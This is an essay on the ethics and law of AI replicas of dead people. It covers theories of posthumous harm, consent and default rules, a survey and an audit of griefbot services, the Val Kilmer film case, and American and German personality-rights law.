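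Chan notes that readers who reject one of Boonin's premises may still reach a conclusion close to his. Someone who thinks an undiscovered affair is wrong only because it breaks a promise will also condemn breaking promises to the dead. Someone who thinks honest relationships are good for people, whether or not they want them, can also conclude that people can be harmed without feeling it.

The argument can also be reversed. Because Partridge was sure that nothing can harm the dead, he also denied that the living can be harmed without feeling it. His position is consistent, but it implies that the wife's life went no worse.

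Boonin says less about how much the wishes of the dead should count, but he suggests weighing them by the strength of the desire. He also compares taking organs from a dead person who refused to donate with secretly taking an organ that a living person will never miss. Chan wanted more guidance on conflicts between the dead and the living, and gives the example of Paris in the late 1700s, when the city moved old bones from overflowing cemeteries into the Catacombs. The dead would probably have objected, but the living clearly benefited. If the stronger desire should win, a widower's desperate need to hear his wife's voice could outweigh her mild distaste for chatbots, but perhaps not her firm refusal.

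Many of the dead had no wishes about replicas. Natsume Soseki, who died in 1916, could not have wanted or refused an android. Defenders of the desire account can appeal to his broader wishes, such as wanting privacy or an honest reputation. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues instead that degradation is bad for people whether or not they mind it. Her example is a man who sexually abuses a woman in a coma, and she argues that abusing a corpse degrades the dead person in the same way. Critics reply that nothing can be bad for people unless it is connected to something they would care about.

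### What a sceptic about harm can still accept

Hauskeller thinks that people can wrong the dead but cannot harm them. He compares harming to kicking, which requires somebody to be there, and wronging to remembering or slandering, which does not. If the brother promised his sister not to make the chatbot, making it in 2026 breaks that promise whether or not she still exists to be made worse off. Partridge also accepted that a person can be wronged without being harmed.

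Taylor denies that the dead can be harmed or wronged. He has a point, because if people must exist for anyone to harm them, perhaps they must also exist for anyone to violate their rights. The promise is the strongest case against him, because the woman was alive when the brother made it and took on the duty.

De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, takes a third position, that strictly speaking we cannot harm the dead, but that they are past human beings with a dignity the living should respect. German courts use a related idea. Even somebody who agrees with Taylor can call a replica disrespectful, because that judgment may concern only the attitude of the replica's maker. A man who programs a replica of his late father to beg for forgiveness on command behaves contemptuously, whatever we think about the father's interests.

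### Whether only the survivors matter

A common objection is that these supposed interests of the dead really belong to the survivors. On this view, the only reason the brother shouldn't make the chatbot is that it will upset his mother.

Nagel's remark about betrayal is the best answer to the objection that only survivors count. If the mother is upset because the chatbot misrepresents her daughter, she already thinks the misrepresentation is bad. Her distress depends on that judgment, so it cannot be the whole reason the misrepresentation is bad. The objection also gives an odd result when the survivors agree. Suppose the mother and brother both love the chatbot, but the daughter had begged them not to make one. If only survivors count, there is nothing wrong with making it. Most people would probably say that the family is overriding something that matters, even if they would forgive it.

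Partridge based a stronger version on the interests of living people in general. Alfred Nobel left his fortune for prizes in science, literature and peace. Suppose his relatives had overturned the will and spent the money on hospitals. In Partridge's view this would not have harmed Nobel, but if people routinely set wills aside, nobody could plan for what happens after their death. Everyone alive therefore has an interest in honouring the wishes of the dead, including the daughter's wish to have no chatbot.

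This covers much of what people want to protect, but it is weak when nobody finds out about the breach or the dead person left no instructions. Luper (2004), in *Posthumous harm*, adds that if events after our death do not harm us, it is irrational to care what happens to our reputations then. Partridge could answer that people care about things besides their own welfare, as Nobel cared about peace. That answer fits Nobel better than the daughter, whose wish was about herself.

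### Three replicas

The theories come apart when we apply them to particular replicas. For a strict hedonist, none of the three below harms the dead.

| Replica of a dead woman | If defeated wishes are harms | If only the living have interests | If the dead have dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and harmless to its users | Harm if she opposed it, benefit if she wanted it | Wrong if it undermines trust in promises and instructions | Acceptable if its users treat it with care |
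| Flattering and false | Harm if she wanted people to know her as she was | Wrong if it misleads people who want the truth | Disrespectful if it hides who she was |
| Never seen by anyone who knew her | Harm if she wanted no replica to exist | Hardly any objection | Depends on what its owner does with it |

The first replica may wrong someone even if it is accurate. A chatbot that faithfully repeats a woman's private opinions of her sisters may be exactly what she feared. Spitale and Germani note that people might be happy for relatives to read their diary after their death but not for an AI to generate new statements from it. The desire account can also support making a replica. Burkett discusses the actor Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. Filmmakers are using generative AI to put him in *As Deep as the Grave*. Kilmer had accepted the part but became too ill to film it, and his family says he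 really wanted to be in it. He had also helped make an AI voice for *Top Gun: Maverick*. If his family is right, the replica fulfils his wish, and on the desire account it may even benefit him.

How a person would feel about the second replica depends largely on what they were like. A vain man might be delighted by a replica that is braver and funnier than he was. A woman who spent years being honest about her alcoholism might hate one that leaves it out. In 2020 the rapper Kanye West gave his then wife, Kim Kardashian, a hologram of her dead father, which told her that she had married "the most genius man in the whole world". Index on Censorship suspects that West steered the script. Her father had died more than ten years before the wedding, so the opinion was invented. Kardashian called the hologram the most thoughtful gift of a lifetime. Her pleasure means that no one can complain on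 her behalf, but it doesn't show that her father would have said it.

The third replica is the hardest case for the view that only survivors matter. A stranger buys a dead woman's old phone, makes a chatbot from her messages and talks to it alone for years. Nobody who knew her is upset, and no one's trust in wills suffers. If people still think the stranger has done something to her, they believe in posthumous harm, wrongs or dignity. If they only find him creepy, they may be judging his character.

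### Digital remains and museum bones

In 2018 the philosophers of information Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed that companies handling digital remains adopt rules modelled on the code of ethics of the International Council of Museums, which requires museums to treat human remains with respect and to consider the beliefs of the communities they came from. On this view, a person's messages and recordings are something like an informational corpse, and a company should not use them merely to make money.

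The proposal is attractive because it avoids the dispute about harm. A curator does not need to decide whether the dead have interests to know that a skeleton should not be treated as a mere object. Spitale and Germani similarly suggest that digital remains may deserve respect much as physical ones do. They point out that relatives often need a court order or an executor's permission to open a dead person's locked accounts, which suggests that many people already think not everyone is entitled to take what is inside.

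The analogy with human remains is weaker in some respects. A museum that returns a skeleton to the descendants no longer has it, but a company that returns an archive of messages may still have copies, as may everyone who received them. A curator can put a misleading label beside a skeleton, but a replica produces new sentences in the first person, which the rules for displaying remains do not cover. Those rules are a better guide to storing and deleting a mother's voicemails than to what her voice clone may say.

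### Replacing the dead and remembering them

The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben worry instead that a replica replaces the dead rather than helping people remember them. Remembering someone means thinking of one particular person who is gone. Somebody who turns to a replica for advice, jokes or company may start to care mainly about those things and treat the dead person as a source of them. Buben described this in 2015 as the danger of treating the dead as replaceable resources.

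This objection does not require the dead to have interests. A widow can fail to remember her husband properly even if nothing she does could harm him. The objection also applies to very accurate replicas, perhaps more strongly, because a poor copy keeps reminding her that he is missing.

Photographs and letters can also stand in for the dead, and most people think they help with remembering. Unlike a replica, though, a photograph cannot take over a dead husband's side of a conversation. A second husband can, and we don't usually accuse widows who remarry of replacing the dead in any objectionable sense. He has his own name and opinions, so the first husband keeps his place as the man who died, whereas a replica takes over the role under the dead man's name.

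Eugenia Kuyda, who made the chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, said the point was to accept his death, not to pretend he was alive. A user might do both at different times. Users are less likely to treat a replica as a replacement for the dead person if it speaks about that person in the third person or answers only with quotations. They may still do so, since some participants in Manning and colleagues' study soon began calling the narrator "grandma".

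Chan mentions African traditions in which the dead remain members of the community for as long as the living remember them, and then cease to exist. For people who believe this, it matters to the dead themselves whether the living remember them or only their replicas. If a family talks to a grandmother's replica every evening and gradually forgets what she was really like, she could cease to exist.

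## What counts as consent from someone who has died

People who disagree about whether the dead have interests can still agree that a replica is easier to defend if the source person wanted one. Medical ethics has the most detailed account of consent. A patient's consent to an operation is valid if it is informed, specific, free and revocable. The patient must understand what the surgeon will do, agree to that particular operation, decide without undue pressure, and be able to change their mind.

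A living person can meet all four conditions for consenting to a replica. Suppose an actress lets a publisher clone her voice for an audiobook. She hears a sample before signing, the contract names the book, and she can afford to turn the job down. If she dislikes the result, she can complain and refuse permission for the next one.

### What death does to the four conditions

Consent doesn't become less voluntary when the person who gave it dies. But a dying father may agree to hours of recording because his children plead for it, and after his death nobody can ask him whether he minded.

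The information a person's consent was based on can go out of date. Somebody who agreed to a chatbot in 2016 could not have known that a single photograph would one day be enough to make a talking portrait. A living person can hear about such changes and reconsider, but someone who has died cannot.

Consent is also hard to make specific, because no form can list every use of a replica. A mother who recorded stories for her grandchildren has not clearly agreed to let her replica give a wedding speech or advise her son about his divorce, and her family can no longer ask her.

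Nobody can withdraw consent to a replica after the source person dies, since only that person was entitled to withdraw it. Wills also become irrevocable at death, and few people think that makes them invalid. But an executor eventually finishes distributing the estate, whereas a replica can keep producing new sentences for decades, and the source person will never hear them.

People can reduce these problems by leaving instructions while they are alive. A woman could write that her replica may answer her children's questions, in text only, for five years, and that her sister can end it sooner. The sister could then stop the replica if she thought the woman would have hated what it was doing, although she would be guessing.

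### Premortem, presumed and proxy consent

Premortem consent is permission the source person gave while alive. It can be a signed list of permitted uses or a casual remark, though a casual remark is much weaker evidence.

Presumed consent is permission that a person never gave but that others infer from the person's character or from what most people would want. A family might argue that Grandfather loved gadgets and told everyone his stories, so he would have enjoyed being a chatbot. But he might have enjoyed telling them because he could watch people's faces, which he could not do as a chatbot.

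Proxy consent is permission from somebody else, usually a spouse, child or executor. Whether the law lets that person sign is a separate matter from whether the signature tells us anything about the dead. A proxy can be answering either of two questions:

- What would she have chosen?
- What do I want?

Medical ethicists call an answer to the first question substituted judgement, and they expect it from relatives who decide for an unconscious patient. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68% of the time. Predictions about replicas may be less accurate, because families have discussed replicas much less often than life support.

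A grieving relative can mistake their own wish for the dead person's. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what evidence would have changed the relative's mind. If a widower would have ordered the replica even after finding a diary entry in which his wife objected to it, he was acting on his own wish. His wish still matters, because he will live with the replica, but it isn't his wife's consent.

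### Organs, sperm and manuscripts

Societies have already had to decide how far to use what the dead leave behind without clear instructions. Since 2020, the law in England has treated most adults as willing to donate organs such as kidneys unless they have refused, though doctors still consult the family. Surgeons need explicit permission to transplant a face or hands. The reason for presuming consent is stronger for kidneys than for faces or hands, because a kidney transplant can save a stranger's life and patients die while waiting for one.

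Posthumous reproduction is closer to replicas because it creates something new that lasts for years. In 1995 a British man, Stephen Blood, fell into a coma with meningitis, and doctors took sperm from him at his wife Diane's request. He died without having given the written consent that British law required for its use. In 1997 the Court of Appeal allowed her to take the sperm abroad for treatment, and she later had two sons. The couple had been trying for a baby, so there was good evidence that he wanted children with her. Whether he wanted to have children after his death is a narrower question, which British fertility patients now answer in writing.

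Franz Kafka left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished writing, but Brod published *The Trial* instead. Brod argued that he had told Kafka he would refuse, and that Kafka could have chosen another executor. Most readers are glad he disobeyed, which suggests that many people will let a large public benefit outweigh the wishes of the dead. Terry Pratchett's wish, by contrast, was carried out in 2017, when a steamroller crushed the hard drive that held his unfinished novels.

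Brod's defence doesn't easily apply to replicas. He published sentences that Kafka had written, but an AI system that completed *The Castle* would put new sentences under Kafka's name.

### Opting in and opting out

Most people die without saying anything about replicas, so the default rule usually determines whether one may be made. An opt-in rule allows a replica only if the person agreed to it, while an opt-out rule allows one unless the person refused. The legal scholars Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey favour an opt-out rule, with an enforceable "do not bot me" clause for those who object.

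The case for an opt-out rule is that few people will fill in a form, so an opt-in rule would deny a replica to many widows whose husbands never thought about it. People with strong objections have a good reason to write them down, and those who didn't perhaps didn't mind much.

The argument from silence is weak, though, because it holds only if the person knew about replicas and had a practical way to refuse them. Natsume Soseki, for example, could have done neither. A family that wrongly holds back can still make the replica if a letter of consent turns up later and the messages survive, but nobody can undo the conversations if the family wrongly goes ahead. Waiting is hard on the mourners, who may want the replica most in the first few months.

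Defaults also influence what people say they want. In an organ donation experiment published in 2003 by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82% of participants agreed to be donors when donation was the default, and 42% when they had to opt in. Under an opt-out rule for replicas, many dead people would therefore probably count as having consented because they had done nothing.

In August 2023, 222 American adults took part in an online survey experiment about the choice of default. They read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, audio and images, but don't know what she would have thought. Participants rated how acceptable this was to society on a five-point scale, then rated it again assuming Catherine's parents agreed. They also said how they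 would feel if they were Catherine or her parents. Finally, a random half learned that Catherine had agreed to such a replica while alive, and the other half that she had opposed it.

| What participants knew about Catherine | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Her wishes were unknown | 11% | 77% |
| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 27% | 57% |
| She had agreed | 58% | 25% |
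| She had opposed it | 3% | 89% |

On average, people who learned that Catherine had agreed to the replica rated it about two points higher than people who learned that she had refused. When she had said nothing either way, ratings were much closer to those for refusal than to those for agreement. Her parents' permission raised ratings, but much less than her own did. A quarter of participants still objected when she had agreed, so her consent did not resolve every concern.

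Among respondents, 28% said they would have agreed to a replica of themselves and 59% said they would have refused. Only 17% said they would have agreed to a replica of Catherine if they had been her parents.

The survey is limited because everyone read the same story about friends and a young woman. A widow who wants to talk to her husband of 50 years might get more sympathy. Every group also learned something new about Catherine's wishes before the last rating, so there was no control group. The sample excludes the people who failed either of two comprehension questions, about a third of the total.

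The researcher combined the results with a simple model of the two defaults. Each person has a net benefit from being replicated, which may be negative, and stating a wish has a cost, *e*, in time or discomfort. Under either rule, people state a wish only if they care enough to pay that cost. The others get the default. The opt-in rule is better for society if

*e* × (*R* − *C*) > *G*

where *R* is the share of people who would bother to refuse under an opt-out rule, and *C* is the share who would bother to consent under an opt-in rule. *G* is the total gain, to the people in the middle and to their relatives, from replicas that only an opt-out rule would allow.

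Since more participants opposed a replica of themselves than wanted one, *R* is probably larger than *C*, and an opt-in rule would save paperwork. *G* is harder to estimate. People in the middle hardly care either way, so *G* depends mostly on their relatives. The researcher expects relatives to gain little from a replica that the dead person did not want. That is plausible if the person firmly refused, but less so if they were indifferent. When participants answered as Catherine's parents, 66% opposed her replica, which gives the researcher's view some support, but they were imagining a replica that her friends had ordered.

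The researcher calls the conclusion in favour of opting in tentative, and the survey doesn't justify a firmer one. The case for opting in is strongest for replicas that companies sell or publish, because these can reach many people who never knew the source person, and a company can check for consent before making one.

### The user's consent

Most arguments about consent concern only the source person. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), by the Cambridge ethicists Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, distinguishes three roles: the data donor, who is the source person; the data recipient, who holds the data after the death; and the service interactant, who talks to the replica. A daughter who has her mother's phone may be both recipient and interactant, while her brother may have neither role until the replica emails him. The paper's principle of mutual consent requires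 agreement from both the donor and the interactant.

An imaginary company called Stay, described in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, illustrates the second half of the principle. An elderly parent secretly pays for a 20-year subscription to a replica, hoping to comfort the family. After the death, one adult child ignores the service and receives a stream of emails in the parent's voice. Another talks to the replica, becomes exhausted, and can't suspend it because that would break the parent's contract. The parent's consent was free and specific, but the result is still bad because no one can agree on behalf of adult children that they will hear from a replica for 20 years.

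The user's consent can also fail to cover what the replica does later. In another of their scenarios, a grandchild makes a replica of a grandmother and enjoys it until the free trial of the premium service ends and the replica starts recommending food delivery in the grandmother's style. The grandchild had agreed to talk to a replica of her but had not agreed to let a company advertise in her name.

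Users are alive, so those who are adults can meet all four conditions for valid consent. Services can ask for their consent before the first message, tell them about changes, and let them leave. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want to restrict replicas of the dead to adult users, and they recommend careful procedures for retiring a replica when a user no longer wants it.

The two ethicists also want designers to seek the source person's consent before death, but they think a ban on replicas of people who never consented is unfeasible. Nowaczyk-Basińska points out that nearly anyone with Internet access and some basic know-how can make one. A ban on specialised services would not stop somebody from pasting a dead father's messages into a general-purpose assistant, which is how many of Li and Lan's interviewees in China made their replicas. The ethicists instead propose that services prompt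 users with questions such as whether they ever talked with the person about how he or she would like to be remembered.

Such a question is easy to add and might stop some people, though a grieving user can click through it in a second. Regulating companies is still worthwhile even if private homes are hard to police. Copyright law doesn't catch everyone who copies a song for a friend, but it still stops companies from selling the copies. A rule could require commercial services to have evidence of consent and exempt private replicas.

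### What 93 services disclose

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, looked at what such services tell the public about consent. They read the landing pages, terms, privacy policies, help pages and app-store listings of 93 products and coded how clearly each product dealt with matters such as permission, objections and deletion. They called information "thin" if it was missing, vague or generic, or if everything depended on the person making the request.

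Of the 93 products, 82 gave little information about consent or authority, 82 gave little about how to object or get something corrected, and 77 gave little about how to delete or export the material. Fifty-three relied on the uploader's word about the person being represented, and only 14 prominently featured people recording or creating their own replica while alive. Eleven had a relatively clear process for reporting impersonation or requesting removal. Most of the others had a generic report form, which may not make clear whether a dead person's relative can use it without an account.

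Of the 93 products, 29 are services that offer AI versions of dead people, the category closest to this subject. The rest are 24 online memorials without conversation, 17 memorial or AI services for pets, 17 platforms for personas or companions, and 6 general tools for copying voices or faces. Of the 53 products concerning dead people, 51 counted as thin on consent, including all 24 static memorials, so 27 of the 29 AI services must have been thin too. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on including memorial pages and pet services.

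One researcher did most of the coding, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have agreed. Shi and DiFranzo rated 20 products as low-confidence, and leaving those out made little difference: 64 of the remaining 73 were thin on consent. They searched mainly in English, so their results are weak evidence about China, South Korea or Japan. They read only public pages and didn't open accounts or submit complaints, so they may have missed companies that ask careful questions after a customer signs up or handle objections well by email.

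Shi and DiFranzo reply that relatives without accounts can see only the public pages. That is a fair reason to want better pages, but we can't tell from them how many replicas lack the source person's consent, because a customer may have a signed letter that the company never asked to see.

### Consent as a replica changes hands

Even a signed letter covers only the replica's creation. Afterwards the company may change the language model, the replica may pass to an heir, or a relative may post it online. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people should be able to trace, at each stage, who authorised the replica and on what basis. They call this "relational authority", because the claims belong to several people and change as the replica moves between them.

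When the American writer James Vlahos learned that his father, John, was dying, he recorded about a dozen hour-long interviews with him. The transcripts came to some 200 pages, and Vlahos built a chatbot that matched questions to stories, jokes and recordings. John's participation is clear, and the chatbot's most characteristic replies can be traced to what he said. Shi and DiFranzo found no public record of who could inherit the chatbot or switch it off, but this mattered little while the chatbot stayed with his son.

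Michael Bommer, a German man with terminal cancer, also took part in making his replica. He recorded 300 phrases for the voice and answered questions about his life for the company Eternos, whose system can use outside language models to produce new answers in his voice. If Eternos replaces one of those models, the same recordings may yield different opinions. According to a German report, the replica would belong to his wife, who could delete it. She wasn't sure she would use it, and Bommer's enthusiasm did not oblige her to.

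Joshua Barbeau began simulating his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, after her death. He had her messages and knew her well enough to judge whether a line sounded like her, but that didn't give him her permission to write new lines in her voice. Shi and DiFranzo found no evidence that she had agreed to anything like the simulation.

In March 2024, strangers posted AI-generated videos of the dead singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. He had not taken part in making them, and they were not intimate. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and asked for the video to be removed. It was reportedly removed later, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that every copy was gone. Labelling the video as AI-generated would not have addressed the father's complaint, and even with his permission, the greeting would not have been something his son had said.

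Shi and DiFranzo propose a record that stays with the replica and shows who made it, what material went into it, and whether the source person took part. Close relatives, people whose photographs or messages were used, and others the replica affects could ask for a review. They wouldn't all get a veto, which is sensible, because one estranged cousin could then block a replica that the source person had carefully planned.

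Such records are a sound idea for anything that leaves the family, but they can only reveal that permission is missing. A perfect record of Barbeau's simulation would show that Pereira never agreed, but whether the simulation should have existed would still depend on the choice between an opt-in and an opt-out rule. Shi and DiFranzo also have not tested whether people would use such records, and a son who makes a chatbot on his own laptop has little reason to keep one.

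### Val Kilmer and the scope of a yes

Val Kilmer's role in *As Deep as the Grave* is a hard case because he clearly agreed to something. His daughter Mercedes says the filmmakers offered him the part of Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, in 2018. He withdrew because of his health. Newsday (2026) reports that the filmmakers shot the film without the character, later decided that the story needed him, and raised the idea of a replica with Kilmer's children. The director says the replica is on screen for an hour and 17 minutes.

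Kilmer's estate gave permission, received payment and supplied archive footage. The filmmakers say they followed the guidelines of the American actors' union. AP (2026) reports that the union's rules allow an authorised representative or the union itself to consent if the performer did not do so before death. Under those rules, the film could have gone ahead even if Kilmer had never heard of AI replicas.

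Mercedes Kilmer goes further in Far Out's *Val Kilmer’s daughter supports bringing him back from the dead with AI*, which quotes her as saying that her father had "approved the use of AI" for this film. Newsday reports that the filmmakers went to the children and doesn't mention his approval, though both accounts can be true. The A.V. Club's *An AI-recreated "Val Kilmer" will appear in film* remarked that the public would have to take the director's word that this was what Kilmer wanted.

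Kilmer's earlier use of AI makes his daughter's claim more believable. After throat cancer damaged his voice, he worked with the company Sonantic to recreate it. TheWrap's *Val Kilmer’s Daughter Defends Late Actor’s AI Film Performance* connects the recreated voice with his appearance in *Top Gun: Maverick*, whereas AP reports only that the filmmakers digitally altered his voice. In either case, he was alive and performing and could hear the result, so his earlier use of AI is weaker evidence about a performance he would never see.

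The question of what he agreed to therefore has several answers:

| Use | Evidence of Kilmer's own agreement |
|---|---|
| Playing Father Fintan himself | He signed on to the film |
| An AI replica playing Father Fintan | His daughter's report, and the director's |
| The replica's expressions, movements and delivery | None, since he could not see them |
| Replicas in other films | None |

Agreeing to act in a film doesn't mean consenting to a replica, because an actor who accepts a part expects to decide how to play it. The filmmakers seem to recognise the difference. Director Coerte Voorhees would not call the result a Kilmer performance and said that Kilmer had "influenced" it. He and his brother John, the producer, also compared it to an actor playing a historical figure, as Kilmer played the singer Jim Morrison in *The Doors*. But audiences of *The Doors* knew they were watching Kilmer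 and not Morrison. The replica's face is meant to be Kilmer's own, and according to The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026), it is notably younger than his was when he died at 65.

If his daughter's report is accurate, the film has better evidence of consent than most replicas of the dead. Kilmer knew the character and the story, and he knew from experience what AI could do with a voice. His daughter isn't a neutral witness, because the estate is being paid, but relatives are often the only people who heard what the dead person wanted. If Kilmer had left a short signed statement or a video, she would not have had to vouch for him.

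An AI-generated Val Kilmer will appear in a film expected in 2027, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026). Celebitchy's *Val Kilmer’s daughter defends her father’s appearance as an AI avatar* reports that when Mercedes Kilmer was asked on television whether the family would put him in other films, she said no, because she wouldn't use his likeness without his permission, "necessarily". She takes her father's agreement to cover one role, but her answer would not bind whoever controls his likeness after her.

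## Legal rights in a dead person's face and voice

Val Kilmer's estate could sell permission for his replica because many American states treat a famous person's face and voice as property that passes to heirs. German courts and Chinese lawmakers base protection on dignity instead. Relatives there can object to misuse on the dead person's behalf, but they do not own the face or voice.

A personality right is any right to control the use of a name, image or voice, and the American version, which is treated as property, is called the right of publicity. An heir who owns this right in a dead singer's voice can sell it to an investment company or license it for an advert she would have hated. Someone who is only a guardian of the voice can't sell that role, which usually ends when the last close relative dies. If somebody uses the voice without permission, an owner can collect money, while a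 guardian may get only an order to stop.

### Dracula, a bust of Martin Luther King and two robots

Bela Lugosi played Count Dracula in Universal's 1931 film and died in 1956. Universal later licensed Dracula merchandise that showed his features, and his widow and son sued. In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), the California Supreme Court ruled against them. The majority held that only Lugosi had the right to exploit his name and face commercially, and only during his lifetime. Chief Justice Rose Bird dissented and would have let heirs control that use for 50 years after a person's death.

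California's legislature soon sided with the heirs, and its statute now protects a person's face and voice for 70 years after death. Lugosi's protection expired on 16 August 2026, so the statute no longer stops a company from selling an android of him, although Universal keeps its copyright in the film until the end of the year.

Martin Luther King never sold his likeness. After his death, American Heritage Products offered plastic busts of him by mail order, against the wishes of the centre that his widow ran. In *Martin Luther King, Jr., Center for Social Change v. American Heritage Products* (1982), the Georgia Supreme Court held that the right of publicity survives death even if the person never used it. The judges saw no reason to give less protection to somebody who had avoided making money from their likeness. The ruling would apply easily to an android of King, since a bust is also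 a physical copy of a face. It would help an ordinary family less, because an unknown grandmother's likeness has little commercial value.

Two later cases about robots had living plaintiffs. Samsung ran an advert for video recorders that showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the game board from *Wheel of Fortune*, and the show's presenter, Vanna White, sued. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the robot's mechanical face was not her "likeness" under California's statute. But it let her sue under the state's judge-made right of publicity, because the wig, gown and board together made it obvious whom Samsung meant. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

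A dead presenter's estate would probably lose the same case because *Lugosi* still governs California's judge-made right, which ends at death, leaving the heirs only the statute. Under the statute, a company could dress a plain robot in the dead woman's wig and gown but could not give it her face.

In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), the actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played Norm and Cliff in the television comedy *Cheers*, sued over two talking robots that they said looked like them. Host had put the robots, one heavy-set and one in a postman's uniform, in its *Cheers*-themed airport bars. It had a licence from Paramount, which owned the characters. The appeals court held that a likeness need not be exact, that a jury should compare the robots with the actors, and that actors don't lose the rights to their own likenesses by playing a part. The parties later settled.

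That reasoning matters for androids of dead actors because California's statute for the dead also protects "likeness". Owning an actor's films does not give a studio the right to sell a robot of him. An imperfect copy may also count as a likeness, so a maker might still be liable if the robot were the wrong height, as one with the standard UBTech body would be.

### California, New York and Tennessee

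*California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*, from Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, explains that California's older statute protecting the dead covered only goods and advertising. Films fell under what the California Senate Judiciary Committee calls the "expressive works" exemption. A committee analysis from the California Assembly mentions James Dean, whom producers cast in a film in 2019, 64 years after his death. The producers had his family's permission, though they probably didn't need it under that statute.

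The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) made it illegal, from 1 January 2025, to produce, distribute or make available a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in an expressive film or sound recording without consent from the estate or family. Violators owe the greater of $10,000 or actual damages, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The law exempts news, satire, criticism and scholarship, fleeting appearances, and documentary or biographical portrayals of people as themselves. A portrayal loses the exemption if its makers intend viewers to mistake it for an authentic recording and viewers do mistake it for one.

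California law defines a "deceased personality" as someone whose name, voice or face had commercial value at death or because of it, which excludes most people. A schoolteacher's name, voice and face usually have no commercial value, so her family has no rights to enforce under this law.

New York has a similar requirement and adds that the person must have lived in the state permanently. *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* has two separate rules. One covers the use of a dead personality on goods or in advertising. The other covers digital replicas in films, sound recordings and live concerts, but only of people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Both last 40 years. Heirs can recover at least $2,000 plus profits, and a court may add punitive damages. They can sue only over uses that happen after they register their claim with the secretary of state.

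New York rewrote the replica rule in December 2025. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) prints the old and new wording together:

- The old rule covered a replica that played a fictional character in a scripted film or performed music live. The new one covers films and sound recordings generally.
- Heirs used to need proof that the public would probably think they had approved. A producer could defeat the claim with a prominent disclaimer in the credits and advertising. The amendment removed both the test and the defence, but the user must now know that the replica is unauthorised.
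- The old definition required a replica so realistic that a reasonable observer would take it for the real person. A "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" representation is now enough.

A novelist isn't a performer, so a producer could put a replica of a dead New York novelist in a thriller without the family's consent.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, protects everyone's name, voice and likeness. Its definition of voice covers any sound, real or simulated, that people can readily identify as a particular person. *The ELVIS Act, explained* (2026), published by Afterlife AI, a company that sells replicas, sets out the main terms. The right lasts ten years after death and then continues until the estate goes two straight years without using the name, voice or likeness commercially. Elvis Presley died in 1977, and his estate could in principle keep control for centuries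 under this rule. Heirs can claim damages and profits, and can sue people who knowingly distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to copy a particular person's voice or likeness. A violation is also a crime, with up to 11 months and 29 days in jail.

### What the replica statutes miss

California law, New York law and the federal bill define a digital replica in nearly the same way, as a computer-generated, highly realistic representation of a person's voice or visual likeness. A chatbot that produces only text is therefore not a digital replica, however closely it imitates the person. The definitions exclude Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his fiancée, and they would also exclude a perfect imitation of a dead columnist's prose.

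The definition also fits androids badly, because it requires an "electronic representation" in a recording, image, film or transmission, and a silicone face on a motorised skull is none of these. The older rules on goods are a better basis for a claim, since a robot for sale is a product. However, those rules exempt art. California's exemption covers a "single and original work of art", which would protect a sculptor's one-off robot but not a factory's output. Philip K. Dick's daughters relied on a similar idea when they said that the android of their father needed no permission.

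### The federal NO FAKES bill

Congress has considered a national right for several years. The current version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual, "living or dead", a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, regardless of fame or where the person lived.

The right would last ten years after death. The owner could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years, by showing authorised public use during the previous two years. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee added that a film or recording still on sale counts as such use. A singer's heirs would qualify as long as her albums stayed on streaming services, while a private family that sells nothing would lose protection after a decade. Heirs of people who died ten or more years before enactment could register within 90 days of the law taking effect if they showed recent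 use.

The bill would also require a licence to be signed and to include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A licence granted during the person's life could last no more than ten years. Kilmer's reported approval of one AI role would not meet these requirements without a signed document, although his estate could sign a new licence.

Private use would remain legal, because liability begins when somebody makes a replica available to the public. Sellers of replica tools would face claims only if they designed or marketed a product mainly for copying specifically identified people without authority. That would cover a "talk to Elvis" app but not a general voice-cloning program. A griefbot service that invites customers to upload anybody's recordings is a less clear case, and its lawyers would argue that it identifies nobody in particular.

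The bill is not law. The committee approved it unanimously (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor, but Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

If Congress passes the bill, the version introduced in May would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. California's replica law took effect one day before that cutoff. New York's amendment came eleven months after it, so the state's wider new rule might lose its force while its weaker earlier rule, with the disclaimer defence, survived.

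### Dignity in Germany

Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* (1936) follows an actor who flatters the Nazis to advance his career. Readers recognised the character as Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor who had once been Mann's brother-in-law. Gründgens died in 1963, and when a West German publisher planned an edition, his adopted son won a court ban on it. The German Federal Constitutional Court let the ban stand in 1971, after its judges split three to three.

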